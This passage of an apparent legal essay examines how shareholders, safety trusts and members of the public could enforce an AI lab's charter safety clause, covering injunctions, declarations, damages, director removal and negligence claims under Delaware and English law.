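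The judge will normally require an investor seeking an injunction to promise to compensate the company if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. American courts can demand security for the same reason. If a lab expects a new model to earn $100 million a week, a ten-week delay could leave the investor owing it $1 billion. A wealthy safety trust might accept that risk, but few small shareholders would.

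The investor also has to know that a release is coming, and labs often announce a model on the day they launch it. The judge took about three months to decide Musk's request for an injunction. A judge can grant a shorter emergency order within days, but only if someone asks in time. Founders could require the company to notify a safety trust as soon as the committee refuses consent, and then to wait 30 days before releasing the model.

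After the release, a shareholder can ask a court for a declaration, a formal ruling that the company broke its charter. The declaration does not order anyone to do anything, but it stops the holder of 51 votes from treating the release as proper. If the directors do the same thing again, they can hardly claim that they misunderstood the clause. That would make it easier to prove bad faith, which a Delaware charter cannot excuse.

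Damages are less promising because a profitable release may have caused the company no loss, and under *Foss* a claim for any loss it did suffer belongs to the company, not the investor.

Removing the directors would do more to change the company's behaviour, but courts rarely do it. In Delaware a stockholder would have to win two cases, the first to establish that a director was disloyal and the second to have the director removed. The judge in the second case can order removal if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. In England shareholders can remove directors by ordinary resolution, but this power is little use to an investor with 5 votes.

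After the company releases a model, an injunction is still useful if the company has kept the weights private, although a judge would worry about customers who rely on the service. If the weights are public too, a declaration is probably more useful than damages because it settles what the company must do next time.

### People outside the company

People harmed by an unsafe release usually own no shares, so they cannot bring any of these shareholder claims. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud cannot sue under section 33 over the lab's failure to consult its safety committee. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce some English contracts that are meant to benefit them, but it expressly excludes a company's articles. Directors of a Delaware PBC owe the public no duty under the balancing rule. A member of the public with no special interest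 in a charity cannot enforce its purposes either, and can only ask an attorney general to act.

Delaware has one possible exception. If a company uses section 204 to cure an unauthorised act, anyone who claims to be substantially and adversely affected by the ratification can ask the Court of Chancery to review it under section 205. A victim could try this, but the company would reply that the model, rather than the later ratification, caused the harm.

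A member of the public could also buy a share and sue over the next breach, but English judges may be unsympathetic to shareholders who sue for the public's benefit. In *Prudential*, the claimants' supporters praised them for pioneering a way to control companies in the public interest. The Court of Appeal replied that "the compulsory regulation of companies is a matter for Parliament."

Victims are more likely to succeed with a claim for their own losses, such as one for negligence or a defective product. They would have to prove that the model caused the harm, which may be difficult if many people had access to it. They could use the safety clause as evidence that the company knew about the risk. Shareholders cannot extinguish the victims' claim by ratifying the breach, because the claim does not belong to the company.
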